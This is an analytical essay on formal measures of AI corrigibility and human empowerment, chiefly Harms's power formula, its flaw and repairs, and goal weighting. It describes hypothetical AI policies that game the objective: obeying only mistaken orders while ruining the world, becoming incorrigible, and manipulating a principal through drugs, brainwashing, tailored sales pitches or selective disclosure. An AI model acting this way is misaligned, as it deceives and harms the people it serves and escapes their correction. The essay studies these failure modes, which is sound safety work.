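Harms called his formula "assuredly wrong" when he published it, and he listed several gaps. One is that it leaves out robustness, which is part of his verbal definition of corrigibility. The formula relies on the AI's beliefs about how the world works, and nothing in the formula makes the AI behave safely if those beliefs are badly wrong. An AI that wrongly believes the shutdown button works will see no reason to repair it. Harms's first guess was that a robust policy is one that changes little as the AI becomes less certain of its beliefs, but he hadn't worked out the details.

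His definition in words also emphasizes avoiding problems that the principal didn't foresee, but the formula has no term for this. If Alice orders a dish that will make her ill, and the domain covers only what she eats, the AI gets the maximum score for serving it promptly and gains nothing by warning her.

The formula also provides no guidance if the AI believes its principal is dead. A dead person can't act on any values, so their power is 0 whatever the AI does, and every option gets the same score. Harms thinks the AI should probably leave a message and shut down, unless it is in the middle of a task. He listed how to formalize this as an open question.

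The last problem is how much computation the formula requires. With three dishes and 201 possible ratings for each, Q contains about 8 million sets of values, and the formula compares them in pairs. Symmetry makes the dinner example easy, but an AI acting in the real world would have to approximate. Harms suggested testing the formula on agents in simple games, but Wilbin's summary of a later interview with him reports that effectively nobody was working full time on corrigibility. Harms also advised against making the formula central to any training process for advanced AI. If developers have to approximate corrigibility anyway, he would rather they trained the AI on carefully chosen examples, because he trusts people to notice subtle misbehavior in a concrete case more than he trusts an approximate equation to prevent it.

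## Why Harms's formula rewards ruining the world

Harms withdrew his formula in late 2025, about a year and a half after he published it. In a follow-up essay, cited in his note in *0. CAST*, he wrote that an AI maximizing the formula would have a reason to become incorrigible, take over the Earth and possibly torture people. He found the error by chance, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request.

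Harms says that before that, none of the researchers who read his essays seemed to notice the problem, and that as far as he knows, no colleague at MIRI had examined the formula seriously. One reader asked why the AI wouldn't push Alice into always ordering pizza, if pizza was the easiest dish to provide. Harms showed that the formula gives no credit for forced orders. The reader then accepted the single-round version, which contained the error, and moved on to cases with several rounds.

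### A policy that Harms overlooked

Both terms of the formula use *v* to judge the outcome, and in both, anyone who reads the principal's values directly finds *w*. The principal acts on *v* in the first term and on *w* in the second.

To expose the flaw, Harms went back to the case of an all-powerful AI and an order that fully reveals the values behind it. The AI's policy is then a function *f* of two things, the values it reads directly and the values behind the order. The principal's power becomes

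power = E[*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*w*, *w*))]

with *v* and *w* both drawn from the fixed distribution Q.

Harms had thought the subtracted term was fairly safe. The AI has no access to *v* there, so it can't aim for the outcome that *v* in particular would hate. He also expected that if the AI tried to make that term smaller by no longer following orders, the first term would fall too.

Both steps fail. The AI doesn't need to know *v* to produce an outcome that is bad by almost any values. It can also tell the two terms apart, because the order and the reading nearly always conflict in the first and always agree in the second. So it can carry out the order when it conflicts with what the principal really wants, and when the two agree, make the world as bad as possible by as many of the values in Q as it can. The first term stays high because the AI obeys there. The second becomes very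 negative, and subtracting it raises the score.

Some carmakers similarly programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only when the software detected an emissions test. The AI passes its test by obeying when the order conflicts with the principal's values, and such conflicts are rare outside the formula.

### Ten goals and a ruined world

Harms described this policy in general terms and gave no numbers. The example below and its scores are added here as an illustration.

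Suppose Q contains ten equally likely goals. Under each goal, its own best outcome is worth 100, the best outcomes of the other nine are worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100. An obedient AI always produces the best outcome for the goal behind the order, so the first term is 100. In the second term, *v* and *w* are the same goal one time in ten, so the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Obedience scores 100 − 10 = 90.

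Under the ruinous policy, the first term falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, because the order and the reading agree by coincidence one time in ten. The second term is −100, because they always agree in that term. The score is 80 − (−100) = 180, twice the score for obedience. No policy can score higher, because the two terms cancel when *v* and *w* are the same goal and differ by at most 200 when they are not, so the maximum is 0.9 × 200 = 180.

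A grid shows where the extra points come from. Let each row stand for the goal that the AI reads and each column for the goal behind the order, and write in each of the 100 squares what the AI does. In the 90 squares off the diagonal, the reading and the order conflict. Those squares appear only in the first term, so the AI does best to obey there. The ten diagonal squares, where the two agree, appear in both terms. The first term counts each of them once, as judged by the principal's own goal. The second subtracts the judgment of all ten goals, including the principal's. The principal's own goal therefore cancels, and what remains is

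contribution of a diagonal square = −(1/100) × (sum of the other nine goals' ratings)

When a principal asks for exactly what they want, the formula gives no weight to what they want and negative weight to what anyone else might want. A ruined world therefore adds 9 points per diagonal square, or 90 in total, which is the difference between the two policies' scores.

Most real cases fall on the diagonal, because people usually ask for what they want. An AI that reads them well will find that their values match their orders, and it will then ruin the world. It faithfully carries out only mistaken orders. If Alice asks for the wrong dish one night in ten, she gets what she ordered only on those nights. Saying the opposite of what she means wouldn't protect her for long, because the AI compares her real values with the values her order reveals, and it would learn what her reversed orders mean.

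Harms thought the AI could easily ruin the world by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as it could into garbage. The other parts of his corrigibility score don't prevent this. The score subtracts the power the principal would have had under the null policy, but that number is the same whatever the AI does, so it doesn't affect which policy scores highest. In a single round, the AI also ruins the world after the principal has acted, so the principal's values are already fixed and the similarity factor stays at 1.

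The AI doesn't have to guess the principal's goal perfectly, either. Suppose it guesses from side channels, is right with probability *r*, and spreads its wrong guesses evenly over the other nine goals. If it ruins the world whenever its guess matches the order, it scores 70 + 110*r*. Obedience scores 90, so this policy scores higher once *r* is above about 18%, when pure chance would give 10%. At 20% accuracy, the AI would ruin the world only one time in five, but it would score 92 and still prefer this to obedience.

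An AI that could detect the principal's values only through their orders couldn't tell the two terms apart. But designers can't get this result just by leaving the side channel out of the AI's model. Harms points out that if they choose a policy using a model without the side channel, and the side channel exists in reality, nobody can know what the policy will do. Designers would have to teach the AI to ignore what it can see of the principal's values, which is harder.

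### Removing the minus sign, or adding a layer

Harms considered two repairs. The obvious one is to drop the subtracted term and maximize the rest:

power′ = E[*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*))]

In the ten-goal example, obedience now scores 100 and the ruinous policy 80, so the AI obeys.

But Harms included the subtracted term so that a score of zero would mean the principal was powerless. The term also cancelled any benefit that would have arrived whatever the principal had asked for, and without it the AI gets credit for those benefits. Suppose the AI could ignore all orders and impose a compromise that each of the ten goals rates at 95. The original formula scores this 95 − 95 = 0, but the repaired one scores it 95, which is more than obedience would earn if one order in ten went wrong and produced another goal's best outcome.

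Harms also worried about what the AI would do when the principal's words are ambiguous. It would then have more reason to act on whatever most of the values in Q have in common. If a more powerful AI would better serve most of those values, it might gather power until the principal makes their meaning clear, which a corrigible agent would not do. The AI would also have a reason to give the principal a clearer way of expressing themselves, since it could score higher if it knew exactly what they wanted, but Harms still found the incentive to gather power worrying.

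His other repair keeps the subtraction but makes the two terms harder to tell apart. It introduces *u*, a third set of values drawn from Q, and has the AI read *u* in the second term while the order expresses *w*:

power* = E[*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*))] − E[*v*(*f*(*u*, *w*))]

The reading is now random and unrelated to the order in both terms, so the AI gains nothing by checking whether the reading matches the order, since a match is equally rare in each term. Obedience scores 100 − 10 = 90. Under the ruinous policy, the first term is 80 and the second is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so the score is 80 − (−1) = 81.

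Obedience scores higher than the ruinous policy under both repairs, but by a small margin that shrinks as Q grows. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the ruinous policy scores 0.2 points lower under the first repair and about 0.1 lower under the second. The order and the reading then agree in only one imagined case in a thousand, so the AI's behavior when a principal asks for what they want hardly affects its score. The AI would neglect that case if doing so gained it a quarter of a point in the others. Margins of 0.1 or 0.2 points could also easily be lost in an approximate version of either formula.

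Harms believed the extra layer would stop the AI from getting anything useful by reading the principal's values. He still disliked the revised formula because it was more complicated, kept the minus sign, and no longer seemed to express cleanly what "power" means.

### Obeying at the expense of every other goal

The minus sign also rewards a more harmful kind of obedience, which was behind Harms's worry in 2024. The AI can shrink the subtracted term by making the world that suits one set of values as bad as possible by the standards of the others.

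In the ten-goal example, suppose the AI can carry out any order in a way that is perfect for the goal behind it and as bad as a ruined world for the other nine. For example, if the principal cares only about having blue walls, the AI paints the walls blue and wrecks the rest of the house. The first term is 100 and the second is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80, so the score is again 100 − (−80) = 180. The extra layer makes no difference because this AI ignores the principal's side channels.

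| Policy | Original formula | Subtracted term dropped | Extra layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Ruin the world if the order matches the principal's values, otherwise obey | 180 | 80 | 81 |
| Obey in the way that is worst for every other goal | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| Ignore orders and impose a compromise that every goal rates at 95 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Dropping the subtracted term removes the incentive to harm other goals but adds none to spare them, so plain obedience and destructive obedience both score 100.

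The destructive kind depends on an outcome that is ideal for the principal and terrible by all other standards, and there may be no such outcome when goals overlap. For example, a world whose air is poisonous to everybody else can't be ideal for a principal who values clean air. But overlap gives only limited protection. With the extra layer, the AI would accept a loss of 10 points for the principal if it could lower the other nine goals' ratings by more than 10 points on average, so it might still poison the air.

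### Subtracting human values

Harms concluded that designers should be extremely cautious about subtracting any term that stands for a person's values, even imagined ones. An optimizer makes a subtracted quantity as small as it can, so if that quantity is how good the world looks to somebody, the optimizer will make the world look bad to them.

Subtracting something is dangerous when the AI can influence it. Turner's non-obstruction also compares what people can achieve with the AI on and with it off, but an AI that has not yet been switched on can't make the "off" world worse. Carey and Everitt's alternative is to shut the AI down partway through, when it could already have made shutdown disastrous, but their caution condition sets a minimum for how good the outcome must be, which Harms's formula did not.

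Measures based on information don't subtract anyone's valuation of the world, so they don't reward ruining it, but they don't penalize it either. If the principal's real values stay fixed, the ruinous policy still links each of the ten possible orders to a different outcome, so its channel capacity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the same as for obedience.

Attainable utility and Heitzig and Potham's individual power do give the policy a low score, as long as the calculation includes the AI's ability to read the person's goal. Both depend on what somebody with a given goal would achieve by pursuing it, and under this policy that person would get a ruined world every time. But both would also give the highest score to the servants who read Alice's mind and ignore her orders. Harms denied those servants credit by separating the values behind the order from the values they read, and that same separation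 lets the AI tell the two terms of his formula apart.

Harms advises keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. His most important conclusion was that people should not trust his math. One reader suspected that the flaw could be fixed and wished somebody would try. Another suggested publishing broken proposals like this one as exercises, with the flaw hidden, because people rarely get to practice finding errors in ambitious theory.

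The counterexample doesn't refute Harms's verbal definition of corrigibility, since no principal can freely fix flaws in a ruined world. He still considers corrigibility the most promising single goal for an advanced AI, although he has become more doubtful that developers could reach it by gradual improvement. The error shows that a few successful examples prove little. The formula gave sensible answers for the queen's dinner and the shutdown button, but neither example included an outcome that everybody would hate.

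Harms still supports formal work. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he writes that it has a limited role in developing current AI systems but is extremely valuable for testing intuitions. Almost none of the more than 100 applications to his new research fund proposed it. One that did won $20,000, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026). Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist, will spend eight weeks trying to define corrigibility in terms of measurable quantities. They also plan to prove that it leads to properties such as accepting shutdown, and to verify the proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step. Harms is unsure whether they will make progress.

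Checking the proof in Lean could have caught Harms's mistake. He had claimed that maximizing the formula would produce obedience, and anyone who tried to prove this would have got stuck on the case where the order and the principal's values agree. But a formula could pass this check and still not capture what people mean by corrigibility, because Lean can't test for that.

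## Which possible goals to count, and with what weight

Neither of Harms's repairs changes Q, the fixed distribution from which his formula draws the other values a principal might have had. A principal has power if things would have gone differently had they wanted something else, so every measure of power needs a list of other things they might have wanted and a weight for each. Turner's non-obstruction uses the set S for this, and Heitzig and Potham's individual power uses a set of goals that all count equally.

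Channel capacity is defined without reference to goals, so it requires no choice of which ones to count, but it also counts useless influence, as with the twenty light switches. In an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), a robot can either help a person with four possible goals or unlock a board of seven switches unrelated to any of them. The person has three turns. With the board, they can flip one switch or none on each turn, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, they can attain any one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes channel capacity therefore unlocks the board, and the person attains none of their goals.

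The help scores 2 bits on individual power, more than the board. But if every arrangement of the switches also counted as a goal, the board would score 6 bits and the help 2.3.

### Why not use the AI's best guess?

Harms considered and rejected weighting each goal by how likely the principal is to have it.

Suppose the AI is certain what Queen Alice wants, so Q puts all its weight on that one goal. The "other" values that the formula draws for comparison are then always her own. This makes its two terms equal, so with perfect servants her local power is 70 − 70 = 0. Information measures have the same problem, because the outcome can't reduce uncertainty about a goal that is already known. With only one possible goal, individual power can't exceed log₂ 1 = 0 bits either.

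Less certainty causes a different problem. Take the one-round shutdown example again, in which principals rate the outcome they want at 100 and the other at −100. Suppose the AI obeys perfectly and Q follows the real probabilities. If the principal wants a shutdown with probability *p*, two draws from Q differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and each difference is worth 200 points:

power = 400 × *p*(1 − *p*)

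A principal who is 99% likely to want a shutdown has a power score of about 4, while one who is equally likely to want a shutdown or not has a score of 100. The AI can therefore raise the score 25-fold by making the principal's wishes unpredictable. Harms's similarity factor, which penalizes changes to the principal's values, isn't strong enough to prevent this. If the principal would have no power under the null policy, the version of the factor Harms suggests reduces the score of 100 to about 20, which is still five times the score for leaving the principal alone.

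The incentive reverses when the principal gets the opposite of what they request. Power is then −4 for the predictable principal and −100 for the erratic one, so the AI gains by making people more single-minded.

Both incentives disappear if the AI cannot affect the weights. Harms's Q therefore does not depend on the environment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise fix their distribution of goals before the interaction begins, though someone still has to choose the fixed weights.

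### Four ways to fix the weights

Equal weights are the simplest option and work for the queen's dinner, but they can't add up to 1 over an infinite list of goals, because any positive weight gives an infinite total and a weight of zero gives a total of zero. There are usually infinitely many possible value functions, so Harms looked for an alternative.

Harms settled on a simplicity weighting, which gives more complex value functions less weight. The usual way to make this exact is to write each function in a formal language and halve its weight for every extra bit in the description. The weights can then add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many functions. Harms calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, and its main merit is that the AI can't change it.

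One drawback is that the weights depend on the language used to describe the goals. A language with a built-in word for "blue" gives goals about blue things short descriptions. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other by using a translating program, so the lengths of a goal's descriptions in two languages differ by no more than the length of the translator. That difference can be ignored in some parts of mathematics but not here, because a translator of only 100 bits allows a goal's weight to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

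The other problem is that simple goals are mostly goals that nobody has. A universe full of identical cubes takes far fewer bits to describe than a daughter who finishes school and keeps in touch. If each of 1,000 human goals takes 30 bits more to describe than the cubes, all of them together weigh about a millionth as much. An AI that couldn't keep every goal attainable would therefore protect the principal's power to get the cubes over their power to achieve the human goals.

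Turner instead starts with a broad set of goals, S, and removes a few. Non-obstruction has to hold for every goal in S, so it needs no weights, but which goals are in S matters a great deal. Besides the silly goals that any AI would obstruct, he considers excluding the goal of maximizing torture. He thinks people would still call an AI corrigible if it refused correction only from somebody it knew had that goal. He also thinks excluding such goals would reduce misuse, though he expects this to be hard to achieve.

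Torture is an easy case, but a principal might also want to end their own life, break a strike or ruin a business rival, and somebody has to decide whether each of these goals belongs in S. Leaving a goal out permits the AI to obstruct it completely, while including it can disqualify an AI that is excellent in every other respect.

Heitzig and Potham want the list of possible goals to be wide rather than carefully chosen. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires that every possible state of the world belong to at least one goal. Some goal is therefore always already satisfied, so individual power never falls below zero. The earlier examples produced negative scores because they counted only final outcomes as goals. The requirement is very weak, though, since a list with the single goal "anything at all" meets it and would give everyone 0 bits of power at all times.

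The paper suggests filling in the list with the help of large language models, which contain a lot of information about what people in general want. This would need statistics about human goals but no data about the particular principal. The AI could still be wrong about people in general. Language models learn most about what people write about most, so a goal that few people write down might be missing or far too vague. The paper's warning about convenient but inaccurate models also applies to sets of goals.

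### Paint and medicine

Even a complete list of goals can give bad results if it divides some goals more finely than others. Suppose a principal can choose among 10 shades of wall paint and 10 medical treatments. If each shade and each treatment counts as one goal, and all of them are attainable with certainty, the principal has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of individual power. If the AI removed every treatment and expanded the choice of paint to 1,000 shades, the principal would have log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 bits, so an AI that maximizes individual power would make the swap.

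The result depends entirely on how somebody divided up the list:

| Goals on the list | 10 shades, 10 treatments | 1,000 shades, no treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Every shade, every treatment | 4.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Light or dark paint, every treatment | 3.6 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Every shade, every treatment in 200 combinations of dose and date | 11.0 bits | 10.0 bits |

The principal's situation is the same in every row. Only the first list favors the swap, and the axioms for individual power can't identify that list as the bad one because they are designed not to depend on what the goals are about.

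*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that some goals come in many more variations than others, which leaves room for error and manipulation. It proposes making every state in the AI's model of the world a goal, so that there is no separate list to tamper with. But the weights then depend on how detailed the model is. A model that distinguishes 1,000 shades of paint but records a patient only as "treated" or "untreated" would make paint overwhelmingly important. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals partly because of this dependence on detail, and preferred broader goals that each cover many states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also treat human goals as few and coarse, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

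Weighting goals by simplicity handles this better. Picking out one shade among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so each shade gets about a thousandth of the weight of paint as a whole, and adding shades splits paint's total weight without increasing it. If paint and medicine are equally easy to describe, the swap no longer raises the score. But if describing medicine takes ten more bits in the chosen language, the treatments again get almost no weight.

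Very broad goals distort the count too. Suppose a list has 20 goals that every possible outcome satisfies. Individual power is then 4.3 bits even for somebody with no influence over anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial check that compares how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing with how often an outcome would satisfy a goal chosen at random from the list. In this example both rates are 100%, so the check gives 0 bits. If people always satisfied the goal they were pursuing, and outcomes satisfied a random goal half the time, it would give 1 bit. Developers could estimate both rates from records of a deployed system if they knew which goal each person was pursuing. The check is a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals, so a reversed interface can also get a positive score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the check for monitoring, not training.

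### Putting values on a common scale

Unlike a list of goals, Harms's value functions record how much better one outcome is than another. Harms confines every rating to the same range, from −100 to 100, because the formula would otherwise arbitrarily favor whichever values used larger numbers. If one possible Alice rated pizza at 80 and another rated it at 80 million, for example, the average over Q would almost entirely reflect the second.

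Harms stops short of stretching each value function to fill the range. Stretching would turn Alice's 80, 10 and −50 into 100, about −8 and −100. If Alice hardly cared about food and her ratings were 1, 0 and −1, stretching would turn them into 100, 0 and −100 and raise her local power with perfect servants from 0.85 to 85. Harms objects that this assumes food is all she cares about. He wants to measure power over one part of life at a time, so the measure has to leave room for values that mostly concern something else.

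In principle, this could also handle the paint and the medicine, since a value function can rate the wrong shade 2 points below the right one and the wrong treatment 150 points below. But Q also contains value functions with those ratings reversed, and neither a uniform nor a simplicity weighting gives them less weight. A shared scale prevents any one value function from dominating the average, but determining which value functions are common requires knowledge of people.

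Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the problem of units because capability always lies between 0 and 1. They see this as protection against "utility monsters", imaginary beings whose enormous utilities outweigh everybody else's. The drawback is that getting a certain shade of paint and getting a life-saving operation can each contribute at most 1.

### Ignoring what matters, or learning it

These difficulties amount to a dilemma:

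1. A measure of power has to decide which possible goals count and how much.
2. That decision either uses information about what matters to people or it doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, the measure can rate a trivial power above a vital one, and an AI that can't provide both will sacrifice the vital one.
4. If it does, somebody has to find out what matters to people, and mistakes about that become mistakes in the measure.
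5. Corrigibility was supposed to be useful before anybody had solved that problem.

The best defense of fixed weights is that their exact values often don't affect what the AI should do. In the shutdown example, the AI does best by obeying whichever request the principal makes, as long as Q gives both a positive weight. The AI learns what the principal wants from the request itself. This works well if the AI can preserve every option until then. When money or time is short, it has to choose which options to preserve before it hears the request, and the treatments may no longer be available when the principal falls ill.

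There is also some practical evidence that an assistant can be useful without guessing at anyone's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training a language model to help people write code, using only existing human work. For each training example, the method selects the longest continuation that another language model can predict well enough, and the assistant learns to write that much and then stop. The assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the important design decisions to the person. The method never infers what the person is trying to build, but it measures predictability with a model trained on human writing, so it still relies on a lot of general knowledge about people.

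In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argues that an AI can't be strongly corrigible over the long term unless it works out human values, and that once it has, corrigibility adds little. He thinks more moderate versions could still be useful while people are building safe AI. Paul Christiano, whose account Armstrong was criticizing, replied that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve instead of by long-term outcomes. That avoids the dilemma but gives up on scoring outcomes with a formula.

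One could defend the formula by replying that setting weights takes much less knowledge than choosing a goal for the AI to pursue. If medicine as a whole counts for only twice as much as paint as a whole, the swap cuts the weighted total roughly in half, however many shades there are. Almost anybody would say that a factor of two is far too low, but it is enough to save the treatments. An AI that pursued a single goal with an error that large might do terrible damage. Armstrong allows that an AI might need to identify only a range of acceptable outcomes, though he thinks even this is most of the work. Harms concedes that his formula requires the AI to develop at least a rough understanding of human values so that it can avoid disturbing them, but he doesn't think designers have to supply that understanding in advance.

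Rough weights based on people in general and then frozen seem the most defensible choice, but they would serve an unusual principal badly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a compromise in which the AI would start out ignorant of the principal's goals, update its beliefs about them, and use those beliefs as the weights. How fast it learned and forgot would determine whether it behaved more like an empowering agent or more like an ordinary assistant.

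But if the weights follow the principal's goals, the AI can raise the weighted sum by persuading the principal to want things that are easier to attain. Suppose the principal is equally likely to want either of two things, and their capabilities to attain them are 1 and 0.2. With ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52. If the AI persuades the principal to want the easier one with 90% probability, the sum rises to 0.90, although the principal can't do anything new.

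## Manipulating the principal to score higher

Fixing the weights in advance stops an AI from raising its score by persuading people to want easier things, but it doesn't protect their values. With perfect servants, Queen Alice's power is 42.7 on Harms's measure whether she has always loved pizza or the AI made her love it last night.

A principal can score higher after being manipulated. Alice orders the wrong dish one time in ten. Suppose a drug would make her order her favorite every time, but would also change which dish is her favorite. Her power would rise to about 50.2, so an AI that maximized power alone would give her the drug.

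Without changing her values, an AI could also pressure her into ordering something else or choose what she learns about the menu. The measures give very different results for these three kinds of influence.

### Changing what the principal wants

Harms's deterrent is the similarity factor, which he suggests calculating as e^(−K). K compares the probability *p* of each set of values under the AI's policy with its probability *p*₀ under the null policy:

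K = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*p*₀)

Suppose Alice would be equally likely to end up preferring pizza or cake if the AI did nothing, and the AI's policy changes this to 90% for pizza and 10% for cake. Then

K = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

and the factor is e^(−0.37) = 0.69. Since this factor multiplies the empowerment gain, the manipulation pays if it raises the gain by more than 1/0.69 − 1, or about 45%. Harms also defines a separate score for manipulation, which is (1 + any loss of power)/similarity − 1. If Alice loses no power, this score is 0.45 too.

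Training the servants without drugging Alice gives a gain of 19.2, and doing both gives 26.8 before adjusting for the change in her preferences. If the drug shifts her preferences to 90/10, the score is 26.8 × 0.69 = 18.5, which is below 19.2, so the AI doesn't drug her. If it shifts them only to 80/20, the score is 26.8 × 0.82, or about 22, so the AI drugs her.

The factor's deterrent effect is also limited. If the AI made it certain that Alice would prefer pizza, the factor would still be 0.5, so brainwashing her completely would raise the score whenever it more than doubled the gain. In general, making one set of values certain multiplies the score by the probability that the principal would have held those values anyway. If the AI were 99% sure that Alice prefers cake, converting her to pizza would reduce its score by 99%, compared with only 50% if it thought both preferences equally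 likely.

Reversing the comparison, so that K averages over the probabilities under the null policy, would make complete conversion prohibitively expensive. But it would weaken the deterrent against making people's values random:

| Chance that Alice prefers pizza, without and with the AI | Factor as Harms defines it | Factor with the comparison reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 80% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
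| 50%, then 90% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 50%, then 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99%, then 50% | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Both versions have a stranger gap, because they compare overall probabilities rather than what happens to any one person. If the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to make Alice love pizza or cake, each preference is still 50% likely before the toss, so the factor is 1 and the AI receives no penalty.

### Lessons, and defenses against other manipulators

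Harms himself noted that the factor penalizes even welcome changes of mind, such as those that follow a lesson on the history of philosophy, and that the AI might brainwash the principal into unlearning the lesson. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about whether anyone can define manipulation precisely, argues that Harms understates the problem, because even plain true facts can change what a person wants. Its author later added that this might be an overstatement.

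In the comments on Harms's essay, a reader objected that the factor also stops the AI from defending the principal against other manipulators, perhaps even when the principal asks for help. Suppose an advertising campaign will move Alice from 50/50 to 90/10 unless the AI blocks it. The null policy now leads to 90/10, so keeping her at 50/50 gives a factor of 0.60. The AI therefore loses 40% of its score by protecting her and none by letting the campaign run.

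Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI couldn't let the principal keep manipulators out with general tools the AI had provided, such as a fortress. In the extreme case, the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of people who would otherwise have done so themselves.

Commenters also asked what the world would be like if the AI did nothing. According to Harms's essay, the principal would probably deactivate an idle AI and build another, which might gradually change the principal's values. The real AI would then score higher by making the same changes. If AIs of this kind copy one another's brainwashing, each has more reason to expect brainwashing from the others.

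Harms's answer was to make the counterfactual last only a moment. In this thought experiment, the AI contains a quantum coin with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of making it freeze. The baseline is what the principal would value if the AI froze for this one minute. Nobody would build a replacement in that time, so there is no rival to imitate. The AI can also build a fortress on request, since a minute's pause in the work would hardly affect what the principal values.

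This deals with the reader's objections, but it barely penalizes slow manipulation. Suppose the AI raises the chance that Alice prefers pizza by a tenth of a percentage point every minute. The chance goes from 50% to 90% in 400 minutes. The factor never falls below 0.99999 in any minute, and the product of all 400 factors is 0.999, compared with 0.69 for the same change measured against a fixed baseline. The short window barely penalizes philosophy lessons for the same reason, so it doesn't distinguish them from slow manipulation. Harms suggested also penalizing the AI for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, which might detect the gradual change, but he offered this only as something to explore.

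Another reader, Seth Herd, thought the principal's own wishes could settle the matter. If people want to learn but not to be manipulated, he argued, a corrigible AI should want that for them. Harms replied with an example. On Monday he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust was unjustified, whereas an AI that acted on what he wanted might rearrange them. Herd answered that he would both want and not want such a change, so the AI should ask him. Harms pointed out that the AI needn't share a person's confusion about what they want, and that an AI that was sure of the answer would have no reason to ask.

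### Steering choices while values stay fixed

The similarity factor can't detect an AI that changes what Alice orders without changing what she wants. Harms relies on his measure of power to detect this. If the AI forces her to order pizza, the two terms of the formula cancel and her power is 0.

An AI might apply weaker pressure, which overrides her order only a fraction *s* of the time. The terms cancel in those cases and keep their usual difference in the rest:

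power = (1 − *s*) × 42.7

Pressure that works one time in ten therefore lowers her power to 38.4, and the AI gains nothing from partial steering either. Harms suspected it could be proved in general that any pressure on the principal's action from a source other than their values disempowers them.

The calculation assumes that the pressure works equally well on every possible Alice, but an AI could tailor it to the real one. Her power is an average over about 8.1 million sets of values. Suppose the AI finds a sales pitch that works only on someone with her exact tastes and makes her order broccoli every night. Her average dinner falls from 70 points to −50 by her own standards. Her power falls by 120 divided by 8.1 million, or about 0.000015 points, because the imaginary Alices with other values can still order freely. She still hates broccoli, so the similarity factor stays at 1.

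The formula doesn't reward the AI for serving Alice broccoli, but it discourages this so weakly that any improvement to the servants worth more than 0.000015 points would outweigh the loss. Turner's non-obstruction handles this case better because it checks each goal separately. The sales pitch lowers attainable utility for Alice's actual goal, so the AI fails the test no matter how well it would have served the other goals.

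### Choosing what the principal gets to know

An AI can also mislead people with true information. Suppose a patient thinks that two treatments each work half the time, when in fact one works in 75% of cases and the other in 67%. The AI shows the patient only the records of the weaker treatment. The patient correctly learns that it works 67% of the time and chooses it over the one they still rate at 50%. Choosing between the treatments by coin toss would have given them a better chance of success, 71%.

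Channel-capacity empowerment doesn't fall here, because the patient was always able to choose the better treatment. Attainable utility falls from 0.71 to 0.67 if the patient would otherwise have picked at random. Attainable utility depends on what people know, so both lies and misleading selections of facts can lower it.

Turner describes honest persuasion as offering true facts without filtering them. But an AI has to filter, because nobody can read everything, and some measures reward filtering. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, the person who sometimes chose the wrong option scored highest with nine options, so an AI could raise their score by 1.72 bits by hiding 91 out of a hundred options.

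A short menu may well be kind to the principal, but the score doesn't depend on which nine options the AI shows. There are about 1.9 trillion possible shortlists, and an AI with any other goal could choose the one that suited it best without lowering its score. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this, because every option on the menu is real. A truthfulness requirement, such as the one Nayebi ranks among his five, would have to cover omissions too. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong says that even ensuring an AI's answers are informative or accurate is an unsolved problem. Christiano agreed in reply that nobody had yet clearly defined a useful concept of corrigibility.

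### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Turner's example of the shoe shopper suggests testing for manipulation by checking whether a person's choice still varies with what they want. If shoppers all buy red shoes regardless of which shoes they like, somebody has manipulated them.

Taken literally, this test is too strict. If an AI tells drivers that the bridge ahead has collapsed, they all turn around, wherever they were going, so the test counts the warning as manipulation when it isn't. Turner's fuller version counts influence as manipulation only if it lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals. It correctly excludes the warning, which raises attainable utility for nearly every driver.

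Cases in which the shopper's goals change are harder. If the test uses the shopper's goals after the conversation, brainwashing them into loving red shoes passes easily. If it uses their earlier goals, some honest conversations fail too. For example, a shopper who learns how a factory treats its workers may decide to stop buying its shoes, and will then be worse at getting the shoes they used to want. Turner's test doesn't distinguish these two shoppers without a further account of which changes of goal are acceptable.

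*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* doubts that a useful account of manipulation exists. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's free will and say he manipulated the person. This treats free will as having no earlier cause. An AI that could predict people well would see all their choices, and even their deepest desires, as effects of their biology and surroundings, including whatever the AI told them. The distinction between manipulation and other influence would become less meaningful to the AI as it became more capable. Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether they like it.

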